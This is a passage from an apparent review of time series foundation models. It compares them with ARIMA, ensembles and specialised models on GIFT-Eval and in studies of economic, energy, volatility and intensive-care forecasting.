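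Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had a MASE of 0.540, the classical average 0.556 and TimesFM-3 0.607. A few series raised TimesFM-3's error, including short-term interest rates, where it extended recent cuts much too far. Only seasonal naive differed significantly from TimesFM-3.

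When accuracy is this close, the choice may depend on speed and licensing. TimesFM-3 took about 25 milliseconds per series on a consumer graphics card, while automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds on one processor core. But the licence for TimesFM-3's weights does not allow commercial use without a separate agreement.

### Systems of several models on GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks, each with its own dataset, frequency and horizon. Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, took the public results of 14 September 2026, added their own system and averaged each entry's MASE rank over the tasks. Their system came third of 130:

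| Entry | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| STRIDE with Synapse | 14.9 |
| EXAONE-Forecast-Agent | 19.2 |
| TW3Cast | 19.4 |
| LS-MoE | 19.7 |
| Toto 2.0, TW3Cast's best single member | 33.8 |
| TW3Cast with selection by backtest alone | 38.0 |

On average, about 14 other entries beat even the leader on each task. Synapse, one of the leader's two parts, adjusts the weights on several foundation models as it forecasts. The second- and fourth-place entries are in the benchmark's category for agentic systems, which use agents or language models to reason about, generate or select forecasts.

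TW3Cast uses no language model. Thierry and Rochet held out the end of each task's training data and used it to choose that task's forecasting method. The basic procedure, which they call a tournament, picked or blended existing foundation models according to their accuracy on the held-out data. They also fine-tuned models on the remaining training data and normally adopted one only if it beat the tournament. The final system used a single fine-tuned model for 16 tasks, an equal-weight blend for 54 and the tournament for 27.

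The tournament alone had a mean rank of 38.0, worse than using Toto 2.0 everywhere. But on the 27 tasks where the final system kept the tournament, its mean rank was 19.8, compared with 28.1 for Toto. Selection therefore helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and the held-out data were informative enough to distinguish them. Fine-tuning also accounts for some of TW3Cast's advantage over its members, so the gap between 19.4 and 33.8 doesn't measure the value of selection alone.

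Ranks also make the differences look larger than they are. On the other 70 tasks, replacing the tournament with the chosen models and blends improved the mean rank from about 45 to about 19, but the median reduction in MASE was only 2%. The entries' scores are so close that a small gain moves a system past many others.

Picking the right model in advance is hard. Compared with the base model that turned out to be most accurate on each task, TW3Cast was better on 37 tasks but more than 10% worse on 30.

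Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier from the Past*, studied a similar problem with one model at a time. They gave the model altered versions of a history, such as only its latest half, and averaged its usual forecast with the forecasts from up to three versions that had done best in backtests. On 53 GIFT-Eval tasks, this reduced the error of the probability forecasts by 0.4% to 1.3% for the four models. Choosing the best version for each forecast after seeing the outcome would have reduced it by 17% to 19%. Much of that larger reduction comes from hindsight, because the closest of many forecasts will look good even if none is reliably better than the others.

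A system of several models needn't be large. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes work in which a bank of small specialists, all trained from one shared model, was competitive while using far fewer parameters for each forecast. According to the survey, selecting among models works best when they have different strengths and is unreliable when there is little data from the new task.

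Later standings changed little at the top. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) reports that its own composed model ranked third of 134 on 23 September, behind the same two leaders. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), published in November, reports that all ten displayed entries were agentic. Only two other entries were statistically indistinguishable from the leader by average rank, but the leading group by average error had about 17 members, including TimesFM-3. A single general model may therefore be about as accurate as the systems that rank above it.

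### Energy, volatility and intensive care

Benchmarks mix many subjects, but most forecasters work in only one. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models and tree-based machine learning on 54 energy datasets, including electricity loads, prices, solar and wind output, and vehicle charging. They ran 17,010 experiments, forecasting one to three days ahead. The table shows root mean squared errors, relative to the typical size of the series, for six of the 13 model versions.

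| Model | Median error | Share of experiments won |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with weather and calendar data | 0.472 | 11% |
| TiRex-2 with weather and calendar data | 0.474 | 9% |
| Chronos-2 with past values only | 0.573 | 5% |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 0.599 | 18% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.611 | 6% |
| Random forest | 0.696 | 3% |

The fine-tuned version of Chronos-2 won most often, but its typical error was far from the best. Fine-tuning made the model very accurate on some series and much worse on others, possibly because it overfitted. A version with lower typical error would be a better choice for someone who needs reliable forecasts for many sites.

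Extra information made as much difference as the choice of model. For wind, solar and other generation that operators can't schedule, adding weather and calendar data reduced Chronos-2's median error from 0.562 to 0.347. The foundation models outperformed the tree-based methods even though only the trees had been trained on each series' full history. The best model varied by category. FlowState, for example, had the lowest error for vehicle charging and household demand, though its overall median error was 0.611.

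Financial volatility is a harder test for general models because economists already have a good specialised model, Log-HAR, which forecasts the logarithm of volatility from its recent daily, weekly and monthly levels. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* compared nine foundation models with Log-HAR and seven other econometric models on 50 stocks, currencies and futures. Six of the nine didn't beat Log-HAR at any horizon. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest, beat it one day, one week and one month ahead, by between 1.1% and 1.6%.

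These results use a loss that penalises underestimates of variance more than overestimates. If the actual variance is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 1.5 a loss of 0.07. Under ordinary squared error, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt also had lower average errors than Log-HAR at every horizon. After a correction for forecasts that were generally too low, Tiny Time Mixers kept its lead only at the one-month horizon.

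The choice among foundation models mattered much more than the choice between the best of them and Log-HAR. For forecasts one day ahead, the foundation models' losses ranged from 1.6% below Log-HAR's to 54% above. An equal average of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR matched the best single model, and it was statistically among the best for at least 98% of assets. The two models make different errors, so a forecaster who averages them doesn't have to choose between them for each asset.

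Intensive care has the most varied data of the three fields. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, forecast up to 94 variables per patient over the next 24 hours, including heart rate, laboratory results and drug doses, in five hospital databases. No model was best for every variable. They combined 14 models in several ways and measured the average reduction in mean squared error relative to the best single model:

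| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Best model for each variable | 3.8% |
| Five best models overall, equal weights | 4.9% |
| Five best models for each variable, equal weights | 7.0% |
| Five best models for each variable, weighted by rank | 7.2% |
| Fitted weights for each variable, shrunk toward the rank weights | 8.7% |

Choosing which models to combine separately for each variable mattered much more than weighting them by rank. Combining several models gained nearly twice as much as picking one per variable. Fitted weights helped most for the variables that hospitals measure least often, with gains of 11.9% for the sparsest third and 3.1% for the densest third. For variables with few observations, the method relied mostly on the rank weights.

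The fitted weights make sense medically. For heart rate, which is recorded nearly every hour for most patients, the weight was spread over several neural networks, and repeating the last value got none. For lactate, which doctors measure far less often, repeating the last value got the largest weight, 0.29.

Fracarolli and Riezler later added boosted trees, ARIMA and exponential smoothing to the pool. The boosted trees became the best single model in all five databases, and an equal average of the models no longer beat them. The advantage of fitted weights fell to between 2.9% and 5.9%, but was still statistically significant in four of the five databases.
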